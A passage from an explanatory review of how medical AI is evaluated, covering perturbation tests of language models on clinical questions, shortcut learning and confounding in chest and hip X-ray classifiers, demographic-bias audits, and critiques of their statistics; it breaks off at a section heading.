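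The students in the first of these studies lost about a third of their correct answers. In the Stanford test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 30%, Gemini 37%, GPT-4o 43% and Llama 47%, while the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, lost 17% and 10%. The comparison is rough because the students were not doctors and answered different questions. Still, the reasoning models lost a smaller share than the students, and Claude lost about the same share, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any drop reveals an absence of reasoning.

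Tam and colleagues ran the same test on 28 models with MMLU, a general benchmark of school and university subjects. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Scores stayed close to normal when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option instead of the correct one, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop. The loss was much smaller in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). Tam and colleagues suggest that models work out the answer to a mathematics problem before checking the options, but compare the options with one another in ethics.

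They also trained a small Llama model on its own correct and incorrect answers to altered questions. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was the correct answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong option. Some of the original drop therefore came from a tendency to avoid that option, which training could change without teaching the model the subject.

### Later versions of the test

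All six models in the Stanford study are now out of date, but newer ones make the same mistake. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three medical benchmarks. On four-option cases from *JAMA*'s Clinical Challenges, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time when that was the correct answer, and GPT-4o did so 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

These figures probably overstate the problem. Guo and colleagues altered the questions automatically and don't describe a clinician's check like the one that removed a third of Stanford's questions. The *JAMA* cases ask what the doctor should do next, and once the best step is removed, another may be defensible. GPT-5.2's rate fell to 25% when the researchers labelled the option "I don't know". That answer would be inaccurate from a model that had identified the right step and found it missing, so the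 drop need not show an unwillingness to admit uncertainty, as the researchers inferred.

*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports that replacing the right answer lowered accuracy in 21 of 23 model configurations. Accuracy fell from 82.5% to 67.0% for D3-27B, the best configuration overall. D3-27B recognised that the right answer was missing in only 70% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

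*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 case vignettes, and in 18 of them the options did not include the reference diagnosis. With "None of the above" added to every case, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases and in none of the other 52. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9 of the 18, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was listed. Scoring only the 18 cases would have made Laya look like the more careful model.

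Some researchers remove the answer options altogether. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the average accuracy of 12 models on 2,576 medical questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to write the answer themselves. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall one. But an item-writing guide on the website of UCNS, an American body that certifies neurology subspecialists, tells medical examiners to write questions that a knowledgeable test-taker can answer with the options covered. The lower score is the better guide to clinical use because real cases don't come with answer options.

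### The same illness in the patient's words

Clinicians write exam cases for other clinicians. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a Gemini model retell 1,000 MedQA cases in three ways. One kept the clinical style, one had the patient talk about money and work, and one had the patient talk about family and tradition and describe symptoms in metaphors. A second check confirmed that the retellings kept every original fact, and three physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases found no fact missing or altered.

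Twelve open models, small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, averaged 63.5% on the clinical retellings, 54.6% on the accounts framed by money and work, and 53.1% on those framed by family and tradition. Every model did worse on both kinds of patient account than on the clinical retellings. In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version has "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease for the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia for the patient's version, which is known for the visual hallucinations the patient had denied.

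Besides differing in style, the patient accounts were over twice as long as the clinical ones, most added some clinically relevant detail such as a home remedy, and the researchers generated them with a more random setting. Length and added detail did not explain the gap. In 84 cases the retelling happened to include the whole original vignette word for word, and the models still scored 6.8 points lower than on the clinical version. No facts were missing in those cases, but the extra text may have distracted the models.

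Physicians did not answer the retold cases, so it is unknown how much accuracy people would lose on them. The examiners' guide provides limited evidence from one real licensing question about a child with kidney disease. When the case description was made longer, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to 66% among the weakest fifth of students but stayed at 98% among the strongest fifth.

Singh and colleagues then tried to repair the loss in the 11 models that could follow the procedures.

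| Procedure | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Both of these | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Extract the facts into a fixed form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

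Telling the models to disregard the patient's style barely changed their accuracy on patient accounts, and it narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the clinical score. Extracting the facts into a form halved the gap but lowered accuracy on both kinds of account, because the form lost information. Having the model rewrite the account as a clinical case halved the gap and improved accuracy on patient accounts, but 34% of the rewritten patient accounts gave an age in years that the patient had not stated, and many contained an invented vital sign, laboratory value or dose. Clinicians would need to see the patient's own words next to any such rewrite.

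### The same case in French

Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, wrote 180 cases in French and translated them into English. Two physicians scored five models' answers in both languages on an 18-point scale, with 3 points for the diagnosis and most of the rest for the reasoning.

| Model | Full marks for diagnosis, English | Full marks for diagnosis, French | Overall English lead, out of 18 |
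|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 85.8% | 86.4% | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1% | 76.1% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 77.8% | 71.4% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.1% | 63.3% | 0.91 |
| BioMistral-7B | 26.4% | 20.6% | 0.78 |

Four of the models did significantly better overall in English, but the differences were small, and only Llama's diagnoses were significantly better. The clearest gap was in the differential diagnosis, where GPT-4-Turbo earned the one available point in 78.1% of English assessments and 65.0% of French ones. That result is shaky because the two physicians barely agreed on this criterion (κ = 0.12). o3 showed no gap, but this is hard to interpret because its median score was the maximum in both languages, which left little room for a difference to appear. The study did not test whether a different prompt would close the gap for the other models.

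### A familiar cue and a decisive fact

A model's answers can be consistent because it sticks to the usual answer even when the case rules it out. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions to provoke this mistake. In one, a patient who was born without a brain takes a blood thinner. Medical texts often mention blood thinners alongside brain bleeds, but this patient cannot have one. In another, the patient has had a limb amputated, and o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

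Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. This study has the human comparison that the Stanford one lacks. The questions were hard for people too, since most of the physicians got 20 of the 100 wrong. The researchers wrote the questions to trip up models, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about performance with ordinary patients, and both models are now old. They also wrote each question from scratch, with no matching version that lacks the decisive fact, so we can't tell whether a model overlooked that fact or would have failed anyway.

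### Adding a disease to a real X-ray

Matched pairs of this kind exist for chest X-rays. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built from existing image generators, that takes a real X-ray and a text prompt such as "right upper lobe mass" and returns the same chest with that finding added. Radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. They saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of images for six conditions, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the researchers dropped those two conditions.

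They then took X-rays without abnormal findings, added one condition at a time, and recorded how four existing classifiers' scores changed for all six conditions. If a classifier detects hernias, adding fluid to the lungs should not raise its hernia score. But the added condition raised the scores for the others in every classifier, though by very different amounts. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the most specific of the four, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points. The classifiers seem to have partly learned to recognise illness in general. As with the chest drain, this would produce a good AUC on ordinary patients, because illnesses tend to occur together.

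Cooke and colleagues describe the predictions of the two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+, as zero-shot. Ark+ was trained on the NIH collection (ChestX-ray14), so the term fits it only loosely.

They next trained a classifier on NIH X-rays and edited copies, so the training data included the same chest with and without each disease. They compared it with a public classifier trained on the NIH collection without edited images.

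| Finding | AUC on NIH X-rays, without → with edited images | AUC on PadChest (Spain), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 → 0.950 | 0.890 → 0.907 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.766 → 0.901 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 → 0.909 | 0.832 → 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 → 0.746 | 0.664 → 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 → 0.922 | 0.784 → 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 → 0.854 | 0.841 → 0.833 |

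The gains at the Spanish hospital were mostly small, apart from hernia, and the score for masses fell slightly. Some of the improvement may come from other differences in how the two classifiers were trained. The new classifier's scores also responded much more specifically to added findings. Training on more real patients helped more than editing. Ark+, which had a much larger training set, reached 0.877 for pneumonia on PadChest.

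### What an edit can prove, and what it can add

If a model's answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, they probably do not depend on that detail. Researchers have to compare the answers case by case, because changes that cancel out do not affect the total score. In Singh and colleagues' study, accuracy fell by about ten points between voices, but agreement between a model's answers to the same case in different voices averaged only κ = 0.57. With four or five options, roughly a third of the answers changed.

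If a model keeps its answer when researchers add distractions, and changes it when they change a decisive finding in the same cases, it is responding to the finding and not to the distractions they tried. This is good evidence that the model detects the finding, but weaker evidence that it reasons clinically.

These conclusions depend on the edit changing only what the researchers intended. For most conditions, RoentMod enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of images without being asked to, so a classifier whose score for an enlarged heart rose after a "pneumonia" edit may have been responding correctly to the image. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the software may also leave changes that radiologists cannot see but a classifier might detect. Testing the classifier on X-rays run through the same software with no disease added would help distinguish its response to these changes from its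 response to the disease.

Training on edited images can also teach a new shortcut. Real patients often have several conditions, but each RoentMod edit was meant to add exactly one, and the classifier trained on the edited images tended to underrate a second condition when one was already present.

Real X-rays of the same patient before and after an illness don't contain the traces that an image generator leaves. Cooke and colleagues found 3,261 such pairs in the NIH collection, with the two X-rays taken within two years of each other, and used them to judge how well RoentMod preserved a patient's anatomy. These pairs could also test a classifier, but the patient will have aged between the two X-rays and may have had a chest drain inserted.

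## Audits for confounding by age, sex, race and hospital

Researchers can't easily edit a patient's age, sex or hospital out of an X-ray, so to check whether a model's score depends on such traits, they usually regroup the patients they already have and recompute the score.

Suppose a test has 500 older patients, of whom 40% are ill, and 500 younger patients, of whom 10% are ill. A model that uses only age, and no signs of disease, flags every older patient and clears every younger one. It flags 200 of the 250 ill patients (80% sensitivity) and clears 450 of the 750 healthy ones (60% specificity). If one ill and one healthy patient are drawn at random, the ill patient is from the older group and the healthy one from the younger group 48% of the time. Both are from the same age group 44% of the time, and these ties count half, so the AUC is 0.70.

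| Patients in the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Stratified: older patients only | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Stratified: younger patients only | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Matched: 250 ill and 250 healthy patients of the same ages | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |
| Reweighted: all 1,000, healthy patients weighted by age | 80% | 20% | 0.50 |

Stratifying scores each age group separately. Matching pairs each ill patient with a healthy one from the same age group, which here discards half the patients. Reweighting keeps everyone but counts each healthy older patient twice and each healthy younger patient as one third, so that the healthy patients have the same age mix as the ill ones. All three methods lower the AUC to 0.50.

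Stratified audits work only for recorded traits, and the groups quickly become too small. Five age bands, two sexes, four racial groups and eleven scanners make 440 combinations, most of which would contain few ill patients or none. Broad bands also leave some confounding behind. An 85-year-old is more likely to be ill than a 61-year-old, so a model that relied only on exact age would still beat chance among "older" patients.

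### Hip fractures and the scanner

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a classifier on 17,587 hip X-rays, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tested it on sets in which half the X-rays showed a fracture, and then matched the patients without fractures to those with fractures on more and more variables.

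| Matched on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (healthy patients drawn at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also scanner, order priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

An audit of only age and sex would have found no problem. Without any image, the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, better than the X-rays did. A model could also identify the scanner from the X-ray (AUC 1.00) and, less reliably, predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). A priority order probably reflects a doctor's suspicion of a fracture, so it resembles the chest drain in patients with a collapsed lung.

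The fully matched test was small, with 411 X-rays from 186 patients. But a classifier that has learned to detect fractures should still perform well after matching. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on another group's hip-fracture model, apparently the one that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later examined for hidden subgroups. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

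### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from figures in scientific publications and from websites, and the 112,120 X-rays of other patients came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly.

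On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Training on sick and healthy patients from the same Spanish region did not solve the problem, because those networks also did much worse on the other data. Performance also dropped with simpler networks, and when the test counted a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

The researchers then looked for the cues the networks used. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the networks often highlighted the letter marking the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the predictions towards the marker's source more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

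Other cues worked in both datasets. The networks could recognise a patient's sex at either source, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back or from back to front. Technicians usually take front-to-back images of patients too ill to stand, so this cue can predict serious illness at almost any hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. They found that half of the performance disappeared on external data. They also showed that the networks could have used cues shared by both datasets for the rest, but did not measure how much these cues contributed.

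Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the contrast or sharpness of half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. These networks had learned nothing about disease, so they should not be able to separate COVID-19 patients from others. On COVIDx, a popular public collection, they separated them with AUCs of 0.84 (sharpness) and 0.81 (contrast). Their AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56 on three collections that medical professionals assembled.

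A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on patients from that collection but 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside ones. A model trained on patients from one American health system, where the sick and healthy came from the same hospitals in the same months, scored 0.78 on patients from that system and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. Internal scores alone would therefore have favored the model that did worse on outside patients. The contrast detector also separated real X-rays from computer-generated ones almost perfectly, which is a reason for caution about tests that use edited images.

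### The CheXzero audit

All of these networks learned from labels. CheXzero did not, and it is about as accurate as radiologists overall. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) audited it in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, using five collections: MIMIC-CXR from Boston (357,167 X-rays), CheXpert from Stanford (223,458), PadChest from Spain (160,736), the NIH collection (112,120) and VinDr from Vietnam (5,323). All five record age and sex, but only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record race.

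Their main measure is the underdiagnosis disparity, the difference between two patient groups in how often the model calls ill patients healthy. For a finding such as lung opacity, this is the difference in the share of cases the model misses. For the label "no finding", it is the difference in how often the model gives that label to patients with an abnormality. In 2021, *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* examined the same kind of error in earlier chest X-ray models.

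In the Boston data, CheXzero wrongly assigned "no finding" more often to women, to patients aged 18 to 40 and to Black patients, and more often still to Black women. The rate for women aged 18 to 40 was about 20 percentage points higher than for women over 80. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, CheXzero's gaps between groups were larger than those of three board-certified radiologists for all three findings the study highlights (a widened central chest, fluid around the lungs and lung opacity). A second prompt-matching model, KAD, gave similar results.

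One audit covered 48 PadChest findings that had more than 100 cases each and that CheXzero detected with an AUC of at least 0.70. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of these findings, and the gap between the youngest adults and the over-80s exceeded 20 points for 45.

They then used linear probes to test whether CheXzero's vectors contain demographic information. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to a frozen model's vectors to predict something the model wasn't trained to predict. On 480 Boston X-rays balanced by age, sex and race, the probes identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and barely better than guessing on race.

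### How much weight the audit's numbers bear

The paper reports p-values as small as 1.58 × 10⁻²⁰⁶ for the difference between the model and the radiologists. A test set of 666 X-rays cannot justify that much certainty. About 5% of the X-rays in the whole Stanford collection are of Black patients, so the test set probably has around 36 such X-rays, roughly half of them of women. Only the X-rays of patients who were ill count towards a miss rate.

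Yang and colleagues used a rank-sum test, which needs many values to rank, but each reader has only one gap per finding. They don't state what they ranked, but they describe drawing 1,000 random resamples of the data, and ranking the model's 1,000 resampled gaps against the radiologists' would explain the figures. If the two sets did not overlap, the test would return a p-value of around 10⁻³²⁷. With 100 resamples each, it would return around 10⁻³⁴ from the same X-rays. Because a p-value of this kind depends on the number of resamples, it is not meaningful evidence of a difference, though the gaps themselves may still be real.

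The confidence intervals also look too narrow. For "multiple nodules" in PadChest, the gap between women and men is 24.1 points, with a 95% interval from 22.5 to 26.0. There were 102 cases, and with 51 in each group, the usual formula gives an interval that extends at least 12 points either side of the gap.

The largest age gap in PadChest, 100 points, is for "tracheostomy tube", so the model must have missed every tube in one age group and none in the other. There were 163 cases across all ages. If they followed the age mix of the whole collection, about 14 patients were aged 18 to 40 and 38 were over 80. Missing all 14 would be compatible with a true miss rate as low as about 77%. Resampling cannot reveal this uncertainty, because every resample of 14 misses contains only misses. The gap is also the most extreme of 48 results. Missing a tracheostomy tube leaves no disease undiagnosed, because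 the tube is a device that a doctor has placed in the patient's windpipe.

The researchers chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity over all patients and applied it to every group. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single cut-off can produce different error rates in two groups even when the AUC is the same for both. Its supervised network detected "no finding" in Boston with an AUC of 0.85 for both Black and white patients. At the shared cut-off, the network gave a false all-clear to 25% of Black patients with an abnormality and 19% of white ones, but it also correctly cleared 80% of healthy Black patients and 75% of healthy white ones. The rates differed because the cut-off fell at a different point in each group's range of scores.

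They then resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same share of ill patients. The rates of false all-clears became nearly equal, at 21% and 20%. For fluid around the lungs, the network still detected fewer cases in Black patients (80%) than in white patients (85%). CheXzero's errors have a similar pattern. Groups with more false all-clears had fewer healthy patients wrongly flagged, as a shared cut-off would produce. This explanation doesn't reduce the harm to patients who get a false all-clear, but the remedy might be a different cut-off instead of a different model.

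The audit is limited evidence about zero-shot models for three other reasons. CheXzero was trained on the Boston X-rays, so the largest analysis did not test it on new patients, although the researchers found similar gaps in other collections. A supervised network of about the same accuracy had larger gaps than CheXzero in Boston but generally smaller ones at the other four sites. Finally, software produced the Boston labels. *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, by Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues, replaced such labels with ones a language model extracted from the reports. The gap between Black and white patients shrank by 18% to 24% and the age gap by 35% to 46%, so some of the measured disparity probably came from label errors.

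### Encoding a trait is not using it

Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in CheXzero's vectors might drive its underdiagnosis, but the probes alone can't establish this. Suppose a model described each X-ray with two numbers, one that rises with fluid in the lungs and one that is higher in women. A probe could read the patient's sex perfectly from the second number, even if the model's disease score used only the first. Glocker and colleagues describe a successful probe as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the trait.

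To test whether a model uses a patient trait, researchers can remove the trait and see whether the diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this with 230,697 Boston X-rays. For each trait, they subtracted the part of a model's vectors that a linear formula could predict from the trait. They then trained a new classifier for each of ten findings and measured how far its AUC fell.

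| Trait | Probe's AUC for the trait | AUC lost on findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

These are averages over six models that had not trained on the Boston data. Sex was the easiest of the 24 traits to detect and made almost no difference. Heart failure was harder to detect but mattered most, because it causes several of the findings, such as fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. The classifier depended more on a trait when it was more strongly linked to a finding among the patients, and the strength of this link explained about half of the variation in dependence.

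CheXzero had the same pattern, though it was trained on these X-rays. Removing race lowered its AUC by 0.0013, but its AUC differed by 0.059 between the best and worst of four racial groups. In the six other models, removing race narrowed the average racial gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to differences between the groups' findings, whose frequency varied by up to 20 percentage points, and to noise in the smaller groups.

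The method removes only the demographic information that a linear formula can capture. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) afterwards, so a nonlinear diagnostic system might use them. The study also used classifiers trained on labelled findings rather than zero-shot prompts, and all its main results come from one hospital.

Automated tools can make a model seem to misuse a trait that it only encodes. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts in a model's vectors and benchmarks 13 of them. On Stanford X-rays, 6 to 8 of the 13 flagged sex in each of seven models. But three of the methods also flagged every artificial dataset that contained no shortcut. Without those three, 3 to 5 of 10 methods flagged sex, and 3 or 4 flagged age and race. On Boston X-rays, 2 or 3 flagged sex, and 2 flagged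 age and race. For each trait, then, at least half of the 10 methods found nothing. The others mostly detected the trait in the vectors, which doesn't show that a diagnosis depends on it.

### When age is evidence

A model may be right to use a patient's traits. In the opening example, suppose an X-ray sign appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at any age. Of the 220 older patients with the sign, 160 are ill (73%). Of the 130 younger patients with it, 40 are ill (31%). Age changes the odds of illness before the test, just as a fever and a cough do, so a model should reach different conclusions from the same sign in older and younger patients.

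This legitimate use of age can produce a large underdiagnosis disparity. If a model gives exactly these probabilities and the hospital flags everyone above 50%, it flags older patients with the sign and no younger patients, so it misses 20% of ill older patients and 100% of ill younger ones. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 25%, it also flags younger patients with the sign, and the miss rate is 20% in both groups. Only the cut-off changed, so an audit that reported just the 80-point gap would have measured the effect of the hospital's choice of cut-off.

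A model that uses age can mislead a doctor who has already taken age into account. The alarm from the model that reads only age is twice as common in ill patients (80%) as in healthy ones (40%), so a doctor who treats it as independent evidence will double the odds of illness. For an older patient, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3 and the doctor's estimate rises from 40% to 57%, although the alarm adds no new information. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this problem by combining their fracture classifier's output with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that learned from both together. An image reader that works alongside a doctor should therefore depend less on age than one that works alone.

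Race is harder to defend as evidence. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, note that sex is a direct cause of some diseases, such as breast cancer, whereas race may affect disease indirectly, for example through income. Such indirect links can vary by place and time, so a model that learned one in one city could be wrong in another.

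A model may legitimately use age, but it should still detect disease within each age group. Two 2026 audits of CT models for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, suggest a failure of this kind. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* and its companion, *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities*, both cover MedImageInsight, MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP. Both used probes trained on labelled scans, so their results are not zero-shot, even though two of the models can match images to text.

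The systems missed 63% to 80% of clots in patients aged 18 to 40, against 31% to 41% in patients aged 75 to 90. The choice of cut-off could explain some of that gap, but MedSigLIP and BiomedCLIP had an AUC of only 0.508 for younger patients, which changing the cut-off cannot improve. Training MedImageInsight's classifier to discard information about age cut the age gap in missed clots from 0.333 to 0.069 and lowered overall AUC by 0.011. The same method was unreliable for BiomedCLIP. Where a model does no better than chance for younger patients, equalizing miss rates would only flag more of them at random.

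*Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, an audit of about 1.3 million chest X-rays by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, also found that age was the largest source of disparity. They classified X-rays as normal or abnormal both by similarity to typical examples of each and with a classifier trained on labels. The trained classifier had a higher AUC on frontal views (0.95–0.97, compared with 0.83–0.87), but the demographic disparities persisted.

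### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

If a model's errors depend on a trait, developers can try to remove the dependence through training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the trait, the training method and the settings. Some methods gave more weight to the group with the worst results. Others penalised a network if a second network could predict the trait from the first network's vectors.

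These corrections worked on the Boston data. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults, and the corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC. But a small gap in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps on outside data varied widely. It was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung. The correlation was negative in five combinations and only weakly positive in three more.

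One network trained at Stanford gave false all-clears to men and women at about the same rate there. In Boston the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving it 3.2 points higher for women than for men, a gap that was not apparent in the Stanford data.

When disease is more common in one group, an imperfect model cannot equalise both its error rates and the share of its alarms that are correct. In the example with the X-ray sign, the 25% cut-off gives both age groups the same sensitivity and specificity, yet 73% of alarms are correct for older patients and 31% for younger ones. The Boston networks showed a version of this conflict, since those with smaller gaps between groups in false all-clears tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

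The researchers recommend choosing the network whose vectors reveal the least about the trait, rather than the one with the smallest gap on data from the training hospital. Over 42 combinations of hospital, diagnosis and trait, this rule gave smaller gaps on outside data, with a reported p-value of 9.6 × 10⁻⁹⁴. Ranking 42 results against 42 others cannot produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the researchers must have ranked their 1,000 resamples. This makes it more likely that the CheXzero p-values, from a study with the same lead author, were calculated the same way.

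The advice seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that removing a trait does not change the gaps. In the 2024 study, networks that encoded age more strongly also had larger age gaps (correlation 0.82 for "no finding"). *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* proposes this kind of correlation as a test for shortcuts. But Kim and colleagues subtracted traits from finished models, while the 2024 study changed how networks trained, which can also change what they learn about the disease. A correlation across networks also does not show whether the encoding causes the gap. Neither study tested a correction on a zero-shot model. The CheXzero audit tested a simple one by adding the trait to the prompt ("The female patient has pneumonia"). This narrowed the gaps for lung opacity and "no finding" but not for pneumonia.

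### Changing one word in a written case

An auditor can change only the patient's race in a written case by editing one word, but cannot do this with an X-ray. If the model's diagnosis changes too, the edit caused the change, although *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* notes that the test cannot show why the model responded to the word.

A changed answer after a demographic swap can be attributed to the swap only if the model answers the same way each time it sees the same text, and language models often don't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) lists audits of emergency triage, the ranking of patients by urgency, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. It also reports that researchers rarely measure how many answers change when the text stays the same. If a model changes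 15% of its answers on a second attempt at the same text and 20% after a swap, the swap accounts for only about five percentage points.

The same doubt applies to several reported figures. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), adding a demographic description to the start of questions changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%). The paper describes these as stress-test results, not estimates of how often this happens in practice. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added demographic details to prompts about dental X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 3.2% of comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7.4% for GPT-5.4 and 14.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4's stated confidence changed in 45.6% of comparisons.

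Better designs measure how much a model's answers vary when the patient's demographics stay the same. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 cases and ran every version 25 times through Chinese language models. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) built 9,346 pairs of emergency cases and included a version that changed only the name, for example from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", while keeping gender and race the same. Any change in urgency after that swap cannot be due to a change in either trait.

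Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, rewrote 286 published radiology cases with four racial or ethnic labels and two sexes. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, to diagnose each version three times. They found ten significant differences in 216 comparisons by race and four in 72 by sex, and concluded that the models are biased. But they did not correct for the number of tests, and at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 11 significant differences by race and 4 by sex.

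All ten differences by race and all four by sex appeared with two of the three prompting styles. The third style, which asked the models to reason step by step, produced none, though about five would be expected by chance. The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning may reduce bias, but the evidence for this is weak because comparisons that share the same answers tend to be significant or not significant together.

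Stronger evidence comes from the care that models recommend, which could differ between groups even when the diagnoses are correct. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who ran 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions, through nine language models and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for high-income patients. These differences remained after correction for multiple tests, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

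These tests assume that the swapped trait is irrelevant, so researchers have to choose cases where that is true. Horiuchi and colleagues excluded 44 of 330 cases because the disease is much more common in one sex. Clinicians wrote the vignettes for *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) so that sex should not affect the list of possible diagnoses or their order. Researchers also need cases where the trait should change the answer, such as lower abdominal pain, which an ovarian cyst can cause in a woman but not in a man.

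## Comparisons with physicians on whole cases

Most of the tests described so far compare a model's answers before and after researchers remove an image, reword a case or change a patient's sex. Other researchers leave the cases unchanged and compare the model's answers with physicians' answers or an answer key.

Two studies published in April 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 models outperformed physicians in every experiment. In *JAMA Network Open*, *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including o1, and found that they usually failed when they had to produce a differential diagnosis.

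### Published case conferences

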